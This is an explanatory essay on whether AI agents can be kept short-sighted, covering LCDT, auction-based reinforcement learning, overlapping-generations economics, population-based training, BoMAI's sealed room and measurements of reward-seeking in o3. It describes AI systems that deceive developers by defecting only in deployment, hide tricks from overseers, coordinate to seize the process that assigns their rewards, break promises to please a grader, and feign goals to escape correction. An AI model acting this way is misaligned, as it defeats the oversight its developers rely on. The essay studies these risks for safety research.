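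Another of Shimi and Hubinger's problems combines deception with uncertainty about which step the agent is in. The agent goes through training and then deployment, but cannot tell them apart. Defecting ends the run, with a payoff of 1 in training and 4 in deployment, and cooperating to the end gives a payoff of 0. With one step of each kind, the best fixed policy is to defect with probability 5/8, which gives an average payoff of about 1.56, compared with 1 for always defecting. (Shimi and Hubinger give a probability of 1/3, which is the answer to the classic puzzle with different payoffs.) An LCDT agent sees no effect of its choice in training, because the effect would pass through an overseer. It prefers to defect in deployment, and since it cannot tell the steps apart, it always defects. Its designers want this, because they can then see the defection in training and correct it.

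LCDT alone does not determine whether an agent presses the button. Pressing it directly reduces the next agent's reward by 10, without any intervening decision, so an LCDT agent that valued the next step would refrain. An LCDT agent with a discount factor of zero would press it, but so would an ordinary CDT agent with the same discount factor.

The fixed prior also allows successive steps to cooperate. Shimi and Hubinger describe an LCDT agent that begins to build a paperclip factory because it predicts that its later self will continue the work, which makes the first step worthwhile. The agent does not think it is influencing its later self. A prior that it will never act again would prevent this cooperation, but one reader objected that an agent with such a prior would also not bother to gather information or think a problem through.

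### Objections to LCDT

Joe Collman's main objection was that the altered diagram can describe an impossible world. Suppose an LCDT agent is considering burning somebody's kite. It initially gives equal probabilities to the owner moving the kite left, moving it right, and gesturing angrily. It has to keep these probabilities after the fire, so it predicts that the kite is gone and that its owner is probably still flying it. Another participant replied that the calculation would still produce a score for every action, because the owner would in effect mime the movements, but agreed that poor predictions could lead to poor choices. Hubinger accepted the incoherence because it appears only when the agent decides and does not affect how the agent learns about the world. He said the agent may know that its action affects the kite's owner but should not care about that effect.

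Collman also noticed that an agent can get the outcome it wants without changing anybody's decision. If it expects a person to press button A, it can rewire the buttons so that A does what B used to do. Shimi answered that developers could catch this in training, because the agent thinks nothing it does will affect what people decide and so has no reason to hide the rewiring. Collman worried that after developers had corrected the tricks they noticed, the ones they missed would remain.

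An LCDT agent may also do great harm for a trivial gain, such as deleting itself to free disk space, because it assumes that its later decisions will be the same regardless. Hubinger replied that LCDT is meant to produce an agent that defects in use if and only if it defects in training, not one that behaves well from the start, so developers would see it delete itself in training and correct it. Collman accepted that LCDT might prevent deception, but thought that an agent indifferent to its effects through other people would behave unacceptably in pursuit of almost any goal. Hubinger proposed giving it only the goal of imitating a trustworthy system, which would not delete itself.

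Another reader raised a problem that LCDT does not address, which is that an agent may not know whether it is the original or a simulated copy. This uncertainty defeats LCDT as it does CDT. A hostile agent could run 1,000 simulated copies of the LCDT agent and reward each one for taking an action the hostile agent favours. If the LCDT agent knew this and thought itself equally likely to be any of the copies or the original, it would put the chance of being a copy above 99.9% and might take the action to get the reward. Cutting the links to other agents would not help, because the reward could come from a simple program that makes no decisions.

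### Whether training removes the cooperation

A common reply is that training will remove such cooperation without any special decision theory. In the button problem, pressing earns 1 more than refraining, whatever the predecessor did. If training reinforces each choice by the reward of its own step, it reinforces pressing and weakens any reasoning that leads the agent to refrain. *Non-myopia stories* accepts this for deals that lower reward in the short term. A later comment on *Open Problems with Myopia* similarly argues that, in suitable environments, policy-gradient training should teach reward-seeking agents to defect in prisoner's dilemmas and refuse counterfactual muggings. Such training makes actions more or less likely according to the reward that followed them.

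The reply is sound, but only for some learning methods. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) argues that methods which learn the value of actions from the present state onwards lead to agents that judge each choice given what they already know. Methods that score behaviour on past, present and future reward together favour the best overall policy, and so produce agents closer to updateless ones. A developer who trains many agents and keeps those with the highest totals would favour a chain that refrains, with 0 each, over one that presses, with −9 each. Even without such selection, a simple Q-learner has sometimes learned to cooperate with its past self.

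Training also acts only on choices that come up during it. If no training episode ever affects another, an agent disposed to refrain loses no reward by it, so training doesn't remove the disposition, and nothing removes it after training ends. *Non-myopia stories* adds that training will reinforce such cooperation if the cooperation raises the immediate reward, as it might when an agent behaves well in training for the sake of a later opportunity. The comment on policy-gradient training also expressed less confidence about an agent that thinks it may be in a simulation, because training may reward the same behaviour that the agent expects the simulator to reward.

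*Fitness-Seekers*, published by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research in January 2026, describes how little cooperation between actions an AI system might need to take over the process that assigns its rewards. Each action in this system is chosen only for its own reward. A single action could hardly achieve the takeover, but several together might, if the last one then gave high rewards to all those that had helped. This has the same form as Parfit's hitchhiker, a puzzle in which a driver rescues a traveller stranded in the desert only if the traveller will pay on reaching town. By then the traveller has nothing to gain from paying, so an agent that follows causal decision theory (CDT) would not pay. The driver foresees this and leaves the agent in the desert.

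Redwood Research notes that, in theory, reinforcement learning selects for agents that do not reciprocate. But once an agent controls the rewards, it can reward its actions at other time steps while giving up almost nothing. A slight regard for those actions, or a rough habit of accepting deals that bring large benefits for a small sacrifice, would then be enough for it to do so, and training puts little pressure on the agent to lose a habit that sacrifices so little. At each step, the agent would still have a reason to leave the risk to other steps. If every action will be rewarded whatever it contributes, the agent does best at each step by holding back and avoiding getting caught.

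## Sale prices that pass later value back to earlier steps

When agents hold back for the sake of a later step, hoping that earlier agents did the same for them, they depend on one another's reasoning. Payment removes the need for this, because an agent with no interest in the future may still leave something valuable behind if it can sell it now.

Suppose the pump has a new owner at each step, and each owner cares only about their own step and sells the pump at the end of it. Nobody will pay for a pump whose patch is about to fail, so patching brings the present owner 5. Repairing brings 2 plus the sale price, so the owner repairs if the next owner will pay more than 3. A repaired pump will bring its next owner 10, and competing buyers would bid up to that amount. The present owner's total for repairing is then 12, which is the undiscounted action value of the repair. (The earlier figure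 of 11 counted the next step at 0.9.)

Prices can carry value back over many steps. Suppose a new pipe brings 1 today, nothing at the next step while the ground settles, and 20 at the step after that. The third owner would pay up to 20 for the pump. The second owner will get no water from it but can resell it for 20, and so would also pay up to 20. The first owner's total for laying the pipe is therefore 21. None of them has to look beyond the next sale. In general, the most that an owner can pay for a pump in state s without making a loss is

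price(s) = max over actions of [ r(s, a) + price(s′) ]

where s′ is the state in which the owner sells it. This is the recursion that defines optimal action values, with γ = 1. *Price recursion is the rational theory of reward* derives a similar one for whole economies, in which the price of a good at its destination corresponds to the action value of sending it there.

### Overlapping generations

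Samuelson (1958), in *An exact consumption-loan model of interest*, asked how people could provide for their old age if nothing they produced could be stored. In a simple version from Farmer (2015), *sam and janet go to college*, each person lives for two periods and gets one apple in youth and none in old age. The old would like some of the young people's apples but have nothing to give in return. Lending does not help because no two people of different generations are both alive for two periods in a row, as Mackensen (1992) explains in *Equilibria in Overlapping Generations Models*. Everyone therefore eats a whole apple when young and starves when old.

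Samuelson's remedy was money. The first old generation offers the young a worthless piece of paper for half an apple. The young accept because they expect to buy half an apple with it when they are old, and everyone is better off from then on. These people care about their own old age, so their discount factor is not zero. But the arrangement links generations that never meet, even though people give no weight to anything after their deaths.

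In Samuelson's main model, people work for two periods and are retired for a third, according to Lee (2019), in *Samuelson's Contributions to Population Theory and Overlapping Generations in Economics*. Younger and older workers can therefore trade with each other, but on poor terms. In one case the interest rate is −70% per twenty-year period, so an older worker who lends 10 apples gets 3 back in retirement. Samuelson thought people could do better by using money, or through a social contract in which the young support the old and are later supported by those not yet born. According to *Overlapping Generations*, a review for the model's fiftieth anniversary, the model showed that a competitive market can be inefficient even without the usual distortions and market failures.

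Unlike the repaired pump, which will bring its buyer 10, the paper money is valuable to the young only if their successors accept it. Hornstein and Krusell, in *Money*, therefore class such money as an asset bubble. They show that another outcome is always possible, in which nobody accepts the paper because nobody expects anyone else to.

Money can also lose its value gradually. Suppose people receive 9 apples when young and 3 when old. Under Hornstein and Krusell's assumptions about tastes, they can eat 6 at each age if the whole stock of money always buys 3 apples. If it buys p apples now, however, the price consistent with everyone's expectations for the next period is

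3p / (9 − 2p)

so a price of 3 stays at 3, but a price of 2 falls to 1.2, then 0.55, then 0.21, and so on towards zero. The young give up fewer apples for money that they expect to lose value.

If people know which period will be the last, the money has no value. Nobody will accept it in that period, so nobody will accept it in the period before, and so on back to the start. If the end comes as a surprise, the last generation bears the loss. Because the last workers will never get the retirement they expected, the economist John Kay compares the arrangement to a Ponzi scheme, which pays early investors with later investors' money.

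### Learning systems that run on payments

Computer scientists have used the same idea to train programs made of many small parts. John Holland's classifier systems, which date from the 1970s, consist of simple rules. In his "bucket brigade" method, these rules bid at each step for the right to act, and the winner pays its bid to the rule that won the previous step. At first, only the rule that acts just before a reward gains anything. That rule can then bid more, so the rule before it receives more, and over many runs the reward passes back along the chain.

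Eric Baum's Hayek machine (1999) enforced property rights more strictly, added new agents and removed those that went broke. It learned to solve harder planning problems in a simulated world of blocks than any earlier learning program had. In *Decentralized Reinforcement Learning*, Chang, Kaushik and colleagues (2020) credit Baum with observing that each agent's best bid should equal the optimal action value of its move. They knew of no proof that the earlier bidding schemes led to the best overall behaviour, so they designed an auction in which they could prove that this behaviour was at least a stable outcome.

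Each agent in their system can perform only one action, such as moving right. All the agents bid at every step, and the highest bidder acts. It collects any reward from the environment and then sells the resulting state to the winner of the next auction. The price it pays for its own turn is the second-highest bid, not its own:

utility = reward + γ × (highest bid at the next step) − (second-highest bid at this step)

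When the winner pays the second-highest bid, an agent does best by bidding exactly what winning is worth to it, because its own bid determines whether it wins but not what it pays. Suppose winning is worth 12 to the agent. If the highest rival bid is 11, the agent would miss a gain of 1 by bidding 10 instead of 12. If the highest rival bid is 13, the agent would win at a loss of 1 by bidding 14 instead of 12.

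The value of winning an auction depends on the bids in the next one. If the agents in the next auction bid their optimal action values, the current winner receives its reward plus γ times the best action value in the next state, and this total equals its own optimal action value. When all the others bid this way, no agent can gain by bidding differently. Each agent can therefore solve a one-step problem, since the price it receives reflects the value of later steps.

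This scheme has a gap because the seller receives the highest bid but the buyer pays only the second-highest. If the top two bids for the repaired pump are 40 and 10, the buyer pays 10 but the seller gets 40, so an earlier owner would give up a reward of 30 to produce a pump worth 10. Weak competition can also let the wrong agent win. If winning is worth 1 to one agent and 2 to another, the first may bid 100 and the second 0. The first then wins and pays nothing, and the second would have to pay 100 to displace it, so neither has a reason to change its bid.

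Chang and colleagues deal with both problems by giving every agent a clone that can perform the same action. An agent and its clone value each turn equally, so at the honest equilibrium the two highest bids are equal and the seller receives what the buyer pays.

Their experiments tested whether agents would learn to bid this way. In the simplest, four actions brought rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and the cloned agents' bids came closest to these values. In another, the agents had to move along a row of six positions, with a reward of 0.8 only at the far end. Three payment rules gave different results:

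| What the seller receives and the buyer pays | Without clones | With clones |
|---|---|---|
| **Both the second-highest bid** | Bids fall almost to zero | Bids closest to the action values overall, and the fastest learning |
| **Both the highest bid** | Bids fall almost to zero | Value reaches the start of the row, but the bids are less accurate |
| **Seller receives the highest, buyer pays the second-highest** | Bubble: the agent that moves left outbids the one that moves right | The same bubble |

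The last row shows that clones alone did not prevent bubbles. Clones make the two highest bids equal in theory, but the trained agents drew their bids partly at random, so a gap remained unless the payment rule removed it.

The system also handled somewhat larger tasks. In a two-room maze, the agents chose among skills that Chang and colleagues had trained beforehand, such as opening a door. When the reward moved from one goal to another, the agents adapted much faster than a single conventional learner with the same skills. In another test, they learned to undo rotations and shifts in images of digits so that a fixed program could recognise the digits, earning an average of 0.933 out of 1. These tasks took few steps, so they are weak evidence of how well prices would work over hundreds of sales.

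### The credit assignment problem as a market

*The Credit Assignment Problem* (Demski, 2019) describes such systems as attempts to solve the general problem of using feedback on a whole strategy to improve its parts. For example, a company that loses money has to work out which product or employee was responsible. Demski describes money as a kind of distributed credit assignment, since no central authority has to trace each success back to its causes.

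The bucket brigade assigned credit badly because what Demski calls parasites, rules that activated useful rules without contributing anything themselves, could grow rich. Suppose an agent that taps the pump wins a turn for 4. The tap changes nothing, but the agent sells the next turn to a repairer for 12, making a profit of 8. If the repairer had bid 12 for the earlier turn, the tapper could not have won it at a profit. But while the repairer is still learning what the turn is worth, the payments will reinforce tapping.

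Holland's field split over this difficulty. One camp stopped assigning credit to individual rules and instead selected whole sets of rules by their overall results. Demski thinks two later methods made the dispute obsolete. Backpropagation, the standard way of training neural networks, correctly passes credit back through a chain of calculations. Q-learning passes credit back through time by learning action values.

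Demski also conjectures, while calling the idea "slightly crazy", that learning to act always requires a separate part that learns to predict. Predictions are easy to correct because the outcome shows the right answer, whereas the outcome of an action does not show what another action would have achieved. If rewards could influence the predictions, parasites might corrupt them too. In the pump market, the buyers make the predictions. A buyer who overpays bears the loss, unlike an overseer who gives a mistaken approval score.

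### How the price can fail

The pump's owner will repair it for the right reason only if the sale price is paid soon enough to matter to the owner, buyers compete and can judge the pump's condition, and someone eventually wants the water. Suppose the owner can also do two things that won't make the pump work tomorrow. Painting over the leak brings in 4 today, and gilding the handle brings in nothing today.

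| Market | Repair | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|
| **Competing buyers who judge the pump correctly** | 2 + 10 = 12 | Patch: 5 |
| **Buyers who pay one step later** | 2 + 0 = 2 | Patch: 5 |
| **Buyers who agree to bid only 2** | 2 + 2 = 4 | Patch: 5 |
| **Buyers who cannot see through paint** | 2 + 10 = 12 | Paint: 4 + 10 = 14 |
| **Buyers who expect to resell a gilded pump for 20** | 2 + 10 = 12 | Gild: 0 + 20 = 20 |

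A payment that arrives tomorrow is worth nothing to an owner who cares only about today. A buyer who cares only about today has no use for a pump that works tomorrow, and one who cares only about tomorrow would spend any amount of today's money on it. The sale therefore has to count in both the seller's step and the buyer's. In Samuelson's model it does, because the old and the young are alive at the same time. Chang and colleagues make it count in both by including the next auction's winning bid in the utility of the present action. Their agents have a discount factor of zero only if a step lasts until the sale goes through.

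Collusion among buyers does its harm before the sale, when the owner decides how to repair the pump. Buyers who agree to bid 2 for a pump in good order can share a gain of 8. An owner who foresees the agreement will patch the pump instead of putting it in good order, leaving them nothing worth buying. A single buyer with no rivals can cause the same harm. Cloned buyers may not reliably prevent low bids if they can reason about each other, because each of two identical buyers might conclude that the other will bid low if it does. Chang and colleagues' experiments did not test this, because their clones were simple networks that turned a state into a bid.

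If buyers cannot tell a painted pump from a repaired one, an owner earns 2 more by painting than by repairing, whatever the price. Every owner paints, buyers discover that the pumps don't work, and the price falls to zero. Owners then go back to patching. Ordinary traders often overcome this distrust with guarantees and reputations, but these do not restrain a seller with a discount factor of zero, because refunds and lost sales would come later. The buyer therefore has to inspect the pump before paying, and the seller has an incentive to fool the buyer during the inspection.

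The gilded pump can sell for 20 even if everyone judges its condition correctly. Each buyer pays because they expect the next one to, as with Samuelson's paper money. If there is a 10% chance that the fashion will end before the next sale, a resale price of 20 is worth only 18 to a buyer who goes by the average, so the price has to keep rising to be worth paying. *Confidence and the Real Value of Money in an Overlapping Generations Economy* (Weil, 1987) proved that a bubble that might burst at any time can exist, but only if its chance of surviving each period is above a certain threshold.

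The repaired pump's price depends on resale only until the pump reaches an owner who wants water. *Price recursion is the rational theory of reward* concedes that a market cannot supply this want itself, though prices can turn consumers' wants into rewards for factories.

### The stamp collector's bargain

Someone outside the chain of time steps can also pay an agent now to bring about a later outcome. *Non-myopia stories* describes a person who offers the stamp-collecting AI some stamps today if it can credibly ensure that the person will be paid tomorrow. The AI cares only about today's stamps, but to get them it acts to ensure that the money will be in the person's account. Unlike cooperation between similar agents, this does not require the AI to treat its choice as evidence about anyone else's.

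A bare promise of payment would not be credible, because tomorrow's collector will care only about tomorrow's stamps and will have no reason to pay for stamps already received. Today's collector must therefore make the payment hard to cancel, for instance by placing the money with a third party before it receives the stamps. If the stamps came first, it would have no reason to arrange the payment, unless that were the only way to get them. Training that rewards each day's total would encourage this bargain, because the bargain brings in more stamps that day.

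The collector would also accept very bad terms. If it could sign away tomorrow's entire budget, it would give up 1,000 of tomorrow's stamps for one extra stamp today. Competing offers might get it a better rate, but it would still sell to the highest bidder, whatever that bidder wanted done tomorrow. A person with a harmful long-term plan could therefore hire an agent that has no long-term aims of its own.

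## Whether training and design can keep the weight on the future at zero

Every mechanism described so far assumes an agent whose own discount factor is zero. A developer can set γ to 0 in a training program, but that setting only controls which rewards reinforce which actions. It doesn't control which goals the trained model ends up with, and a model that gives weight to later steps may still behave well throughout training.

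### Myopic training and myopic cognition

Myopic training reinforces each action using only the reward from that step. Myopic cognition is internal decision-making that gives later steps no weight, however the agent was trained. Ngo, Shah and Hubinger disagreed about how useful myopic training is, but all three accepted that it does not necessarily lead to myopic cognition.

Ngo argues that training on approval scores develops a model's ability to plan, even though γ is 0. The best scores for the pump jobs are their action values, 11 for repairing and 5 for patching. To predict those scores in unfamiliar cases, the model has to work out what will happen to the pump tomorrow. Once it can do that, it might repair the pump because the owner will approve, or because it wants the pump to run well. It scores 11 either way, so training reinforces both motives equally.

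Hubinger also thought it plausible that ordinary training could produce a model with myopic cognition. He cared more about whether the model's cognition was myopic than about how it was trained, because only myopic cognition would remove its motive to deceive its developers.

### The span over which training applies pressure

Even the claim that training ignores later steps needs checking. In *Two concepts of an "episode"*, Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about risks from AI, distinguishes the unit that developers call an episode from the incentivized episode. The incentivized episode is the span of time after an action over which training directly penalises a model for ignoring consequences. If training lasts six months, this span cannot exceed six months, because events after training cannot affect any adjustment to the model, but it may be much shorter.

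Developers usually call a natural unit an episode, such as a game of chess or a conversation with a user. This unit often matches the incentivized episode, because developers tend to give a reward at the end of the unit and then reset the environment. But if a developer treats each hour-long task as an episode and revises its reward a month later, after seeing the results, the incentivized episode lasts a month. The two also differ in language models, because training on next-word prediction shapes a model's computation for later words as well.

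Training need not favour far-sighted behaviour, even when one episode can affect the next. As in the button problem, a method that reinforces each action only by its own reward discourages sacrifices for later episodes, however much those episodes gain. Carlsmith once found it natural to assume that training must favour such sacrifices, because a model that makes them collects more reward overall, but he came to think this is wrong for at least some training methods.

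A short incentivized episode doesn't guarantee a short-sighted model. Carlsmith compares training to evolution. Some people care about what happens over the next trillion years, even though evolution has run for only a few billion and so cannot have selected for that concern.

### Playing against one's past self

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) tested whether learners with a discount factor of zero ignore later steps. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change that a learning system causes in its own future inputs, as when a news feed alters its readers' interests. The paper calls an incentive to cause such a shift hidden if the learner behaves as though the incentive did not exist.

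In their main test, an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous action, which it cannot observe. Its reward depends on both choices:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| **Defected last step** | −0.5 | −1 |
| **Cooperated last step** | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always raises the present step's reward by 0.5 and lowers the next step's reward by 1. An agent that always defects therefore averages −0.5, while one that always cooperates averages 0. An agent with γ above 0.5 would cooperate. The agents in the test had γ = 0, so they should have defected.

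Learners trained with an ordinary policy-gradient method almost never cooperated. When Krueger and colleagues added population-based training, many did, even though every learner still had a discount factor of zero and the rewards were the same. This method trains many learners side by side. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best-performing fifth and randomly adjusts settings such as the learning rate. Larger populations and shorter intervals made cooperation more common.

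The obvious explanation is that selection between learners works over a longer period than the training of each one. Krueger and colleagues confirmed that this can happen. They used a different outer loop, which maximised the total reward over a chosen number of steps, and it produced cooperation only when that number was greater than one.

Population-based training, however, produced cooperation even when it compared learners after every step. This seems to happen because a learner's actions are correlated over time. A learner that cooperates now probably cooperated on the previous step too, so it tends to be receiving the benefit of that earlier cooperation. If one learner in a fully cooperative population switches to defecting, it earns 0.5 once and may be copied, but from then on it earns −0.5 while the cooperators earn 0, so selection starts to remove it. This has the same form as superrational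 cooperation between time steps, except that no learner has to reason about the others.

The same correlation can mislead a single learner. Krueger and colleagues tested Q-learning with γ = 0, in which the agent estimates each action's value by averaging the rewards that followed it. If the agent's previous action were equally likely to be cooperation or defection, defecting would average 0 and cooperating −0.5. But an agent that tends to repeat its last action mostly cooperates after cooperating, which earns 0, and defects after defecting, which earns −0.5. In 10 of 30 runs, the two estimates stayed almost equal, at about −0.07, and the agent cooperated most of the time. In some of these runs, the agent was still cooperating after 50,000 steps.

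The agent in this experiment began as if it had just cooperated, with one artificial memory of defecting and earning −0.5. Without this kind of start, it always learned to defect. The experiment therefore shows that setting γ to 0 does not guarantee defection, but it gives little reason to expect cooperation from Q-learning in general.

Krueger and colleagues tried a remedy called context swapping, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step. A learner that cooperates then benefits whichever learner arrives next and gains no advantage over its rivals. With swapping, none of the Q-learning runs cooperated most of the time, and cooperation in population-based training fell to nearly the normal level, although small populations with very short intervals still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

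Context swapping failed in a more realistic test, a simulated news service. Showing readers an article increased their interest in its topic, and readers who liked what they saw came back more often. The recommender only had to predict clicks. With population-based training it became accurate sooner, but it also changed readers' interests more and changed the mix of readers faster. Swapping did not noticeably reduce these changes. Krueger and colleagues suggest that swapping was unsuitable here because the copies of the service came to differ, so the best recommendations in one were no longer the best in another.

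Developers can create an outer loop without intending to. *Non-myopia stories* points out that engineers who try several training set-ups and keep the one with the best long-run results are also selecting across episodes. But they choose among far fewer candidates than population-based training does, and the post leaves open whether this selection is strong enough to matter. Carlsmith thinks outer loops may exert much weaker pressure than direct adjustments to each model. The danger is greatest when selection is automatic, frequent and based on results that earlier episodes can influence.

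### Other routes to long-term goals

A long-term goal could also develop without an outer loop, because it is easier to represent. "Collect as many stamps as possible" is a shorter description than "collect as many stamps as possible before midnight". If training favours simple goals and both earn the same reward, it may produce the one without a deadline. Carlsmith adds in *Two sources of beyond-episode goals* that a model given five minutes for a mathematics problem need not stop caring about the solution when the time is up.

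A model may also learn a limit in units that don't correspond to hours and days. For example, it might learn to finish a job within 100 clicks, because it never had more in training. In use, those 100 clicks could be spread over several weeks.

But some very simple goals involve no later consequences. A model's goal might be to give an honest answer, regardless of what the answer leads to. Training also penalises a long-term goal whenever acting on it lowers the model's present reward. Carlsmith imagines the mathematics model spending its five minutes on a passionate letter urging the world to solve the problem within the next century. The letter might improve the chances of an eventual solution, but it would earn a poor score.

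Developers can create such conflicts deliberately. They could offer a coin-collecting model fewer coins now for more coins later and penalise it for accepting. In the pump example, they could give the agent the option of spending a step to secure a score of 40 for its next job, and reinforce it for repairing the pump instead. This should work well on a model that doesn't know it is in training. A model that does know might refuse the offer because it wants more coins later and expects developers to change it if it accepts. The simplicity argument is therefore most worrying if developers introduce the conflicts only after the model knows it is in training, or never introduce them.

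Language models could also get long-term goals from the people and characters they simulate. *Non-myopia stories* gives the example of asking a powerful model how Elon Musk would run a business. A faithful simulation would pursue Musk's long-term aims for as long as it ran. The post also suggests that a model trained for a short-term task might start playing a character with its own plans, such as an AI that wants to escape. People can already get models to abandon their trained behaviour by drawing them into a role.

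A model can simulate a planner without adopting the planner's goals, though, as Hubinger argued in defence of imitators. A role may also end with the conversation that prompted it, and training will discourage roles that lower the score. The risk is higher if the model has tools and works for a long time outside training, because the character's choices then have real effects and nothing corrects them.

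Basing a model's reward on a forecast could teach the model to aim for the forecast outcome. Suppose a programmer rewards a model for each new feature according to how many users the feature seems likely to attract. To predict the reward, the model may learn to simulate the product's future and count the users. *Non-myopia stories* concludes that a model which picks features this way has in effect acquired a long-term goal. That doesn't follow, because the model might count future users only to predict the programmer's score.

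Carlsmith considers a company that rewards an AI now for actions likely to raise profits later. The AI could learn to pursue either good assessments or the profits themselves. If the assessments are accurate and hard to manipulate, an AI that pursues profits directly may score at least as well, because it spends no effort thinking about its assessor. Forecasts are also vaguer than results, so an assessor might correctly expect a strategy to make money without being able to tell that it will harm other people. The assessor might then reinforce a worse long-term goal than the one intended.

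This is an awkward problem for approval-based methods such as MONA, because their usefulness comes from the forecast. The two motives lead to different choices only when the overseer is wrong and the model knows it. In the doomed-repair case, an agent that cares about the pump loses 6 points of approval. If such a case comes up once in 1,000 jobs, the average loss is only 0.006 points per job. A better overseer makes these cases rarer, which further weakens the pressure towards the short-sighted motive. Developers could deliberately add more of them, but that would train the agent to make repairs it knows are useless.

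Finally, caring about later steps could itself raise the reward during training. *Non-myopia stories* takes this argument from Hubinger and applies it to a collector that wants only blue stamps, though its reward counts stamps of every colour. If the collector cared only about today, it would pass up other stamps and score badly. If it cared about blue stamps indefinitely and understood that training could change its goal, it would collect every colour for now to pursue blue ones later. Its score would rise, so training might lengthen its time horizon instead of correcting its preference for blue.

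Carlsmith doubts that training could easily find this solution. Gradient descent makes many tiny changes, and each has to improve the score. A collector that cares about blue stamps for two days instead of one probably still has no reason to pretend, especially if it can't escape correction within that time. Carlsmith compares the task to slightly adjusting a few brain connections to turn someone who wants to spend the evening with their family into someone devoted to the distant future. He doesn't rule out that training could do it, because models have so many adjustable numbers that intuition is a poor guide to what small changes can achieve. It is easier to see how training could strengthen a minor long-term drive that had already arisen for another reason and was improving the score.

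### An agent in a sealed room

Another approach is to write the objective into the agent's program and use a physical barrier to keep anything outside from affecting it. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes such an agent, BoMAI ("Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence"). It runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1.

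BoMAI plans over a whole episode. With m exchanges in an episode, numbered from 0, its aim at exchange j is to maximise the expected value of

rⱼ + rⱼ₊₁ + … + rₘ₋₁

and it gives no weight to rewards in later episodes. If an entire episode counts as one step, BoMAI has a discount factor of zero.

The room has one door, and pressing the button to open it ends the episode before the door opens. Any remaining exchanges get a reward of 0. BoMAI could persuade the operator to do something outside, such as bribe an official or copy its program to another computer. But the operator can do this only after leaving the room, when all the rewards BoMAI is maximizing are already fixed. Gaining power outside the room therefore cannot increase its reward. The operator can still reward a research proposal for its likely long-term benefits, so the design is a form of far-sighted approval in which each episode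 is a step, and the room ensures that the step ends before the operator can act outside.

The walls around BoMAI do not determine what it believes about its reward. It learns a model of the world from experience, and two models might fit everything it has seen. In one, its reward is the number the operator types. In the other, it is the number stored in the computer's memory, which somebody could change after the episode. If BoMAI believed the second model, it might trick the operator into starting a process outside that eventually altered the stored number. Cohen and colleagues conclude that a causal diagram with no path from the outside world to the reward does not by itself prove that an agent will behave well. The same caution applies to the theorem about MONA's incentives, because it describes the agent's actual situation and not what a trained model believes about it.

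Their solution is to make BoMAI favour world-models that need little memory during an episode. Before it has seen any evidence, it gives a model that uses ℓ cells of memory a weight proportional to

β^ℓ

where β is between 0 and 1. With β = 0.1, for instance, three extra cells make a model 1,000 times less probable at the start. A model in which outside events affect the present reward has to keep track of those events during the episode. A model in which they don't can leave the outside world frozen until the door opens, so it should need less memory.

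Cohen and colleagues call a world-model benign if the reward in it does not depend on outside events caused by BoMAI's actions in that episode. They prove that the probability that BoMAI eventually uses only benign models approaches 1 as β approaches 0. They also prove that BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward as a human mentor, who takes over for some episodes so that it can learn, but does so less and less often.

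These results assume that the true world is among the models BoMAI considers, that nobody has tampered with the computer, and that every sufficiently accurate model that isn't benign uses more memory than the true one. To support the memory assumption, Cohen and colleagues report that successful game-playing programs used more memory in larger environments, but this is only loosely related to what the proof requires.

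The guarantee also applies only in the long run. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), a later paper on the same agent, offers only informal arguments about the period before BoMAI settles on benign models. One is that BoMAI will be harmless as long as it believes that no more reward can come once the door opens. BoMAI is also impossible to build as described, because it would have to simulate the whole world many times over. Since the operator rewards answers before trying them out, BoMAI has an incentive to be convincing, which is the same as being correct only if the operator can tell correct answers from incorrect ones.

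BoMAI is still the clearest account of what a guarantee would need. Meeting those requirements would make an AI system much less useful, because a system that browses the web or runs programs for days affects the outside world long before its reward is fixed.

### How far ahead reward-seeking models look

Recent work has begun to examine what large trained models pursue. One possibility is reward itself. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. The grader is the automated process that scores the model's work. A model trying to satisfy the grader usually acts like one trying to do what its developers intend, so the researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, changed models' beliefs about what the grader rewards and observed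 the effect on their behaviour.

Researchers trained two copies of a model on invented documents. In one set, the grader valued finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership valued honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. Each copy then faced a coding task that it could finish only by breaking an explicit promise. The models were early and late versions of OpenAI's o3, saved during capabilities training and before any safety training. The table shows how often the models broke the promise.

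| | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Early version** | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| **Late version** | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

As training went on, o3 also increasingly followed the grader's supposed taste in programming style across 14 coding tests, although the trend varied in strength. Its responses to differences between other authorities, such as users and company leaders, changed much less. In a separate experiment, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 33 percentage points, and a version trained to cheat on tests shifted by an average of 86 points.

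This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model more sensitive to what it thinks earns reward, but it doesn't show how far ahead the model looks. Højmark and colleagues note that their measure covers both models that seek reward for its own sake and models that seek it now to protect some later aim. Only the first kind could have a discount factor of zero. To separate them, researchers might instead change a model's beliefs about what will happen to it later if it pleases the grader.

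Models that want reward for its own sake can also differ in their time horizon. Redwood Research distinguishes those that want reward for the whole episode from those that want it only for the present action. When a single reward arrives at the end of an episode and counts in full for every action, the two behave identically, so training does not favour either. MONA gives different actions different rewards, which favours models that care about one action at a time, but Redwood Research cautions that it could also produce a mix of other motives.

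A model that cares about the whole episode looks only as far ahead as it thinks the episode lasts. If the episode consists of building one piece of software and then receiving a reward, the model has little opportunity to seize control of anything first. If it treats its entire period of use as one episode, seizing control could be its best strategy. A model might even count the rewards of every copy that shares its weights. Training would discourage this only where helping another copy lowers the model's own reward, for example when its job is to report that copy's cheating.

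Carlsmith suspects that longer training episodes make open-ended goals somewhat more likely, because the model gets used to thinking about distant consequences and becomes better at predicting them. But he observes that even month-long episodes put no pressure on a model to care about distant galaxies trillions of years from now.

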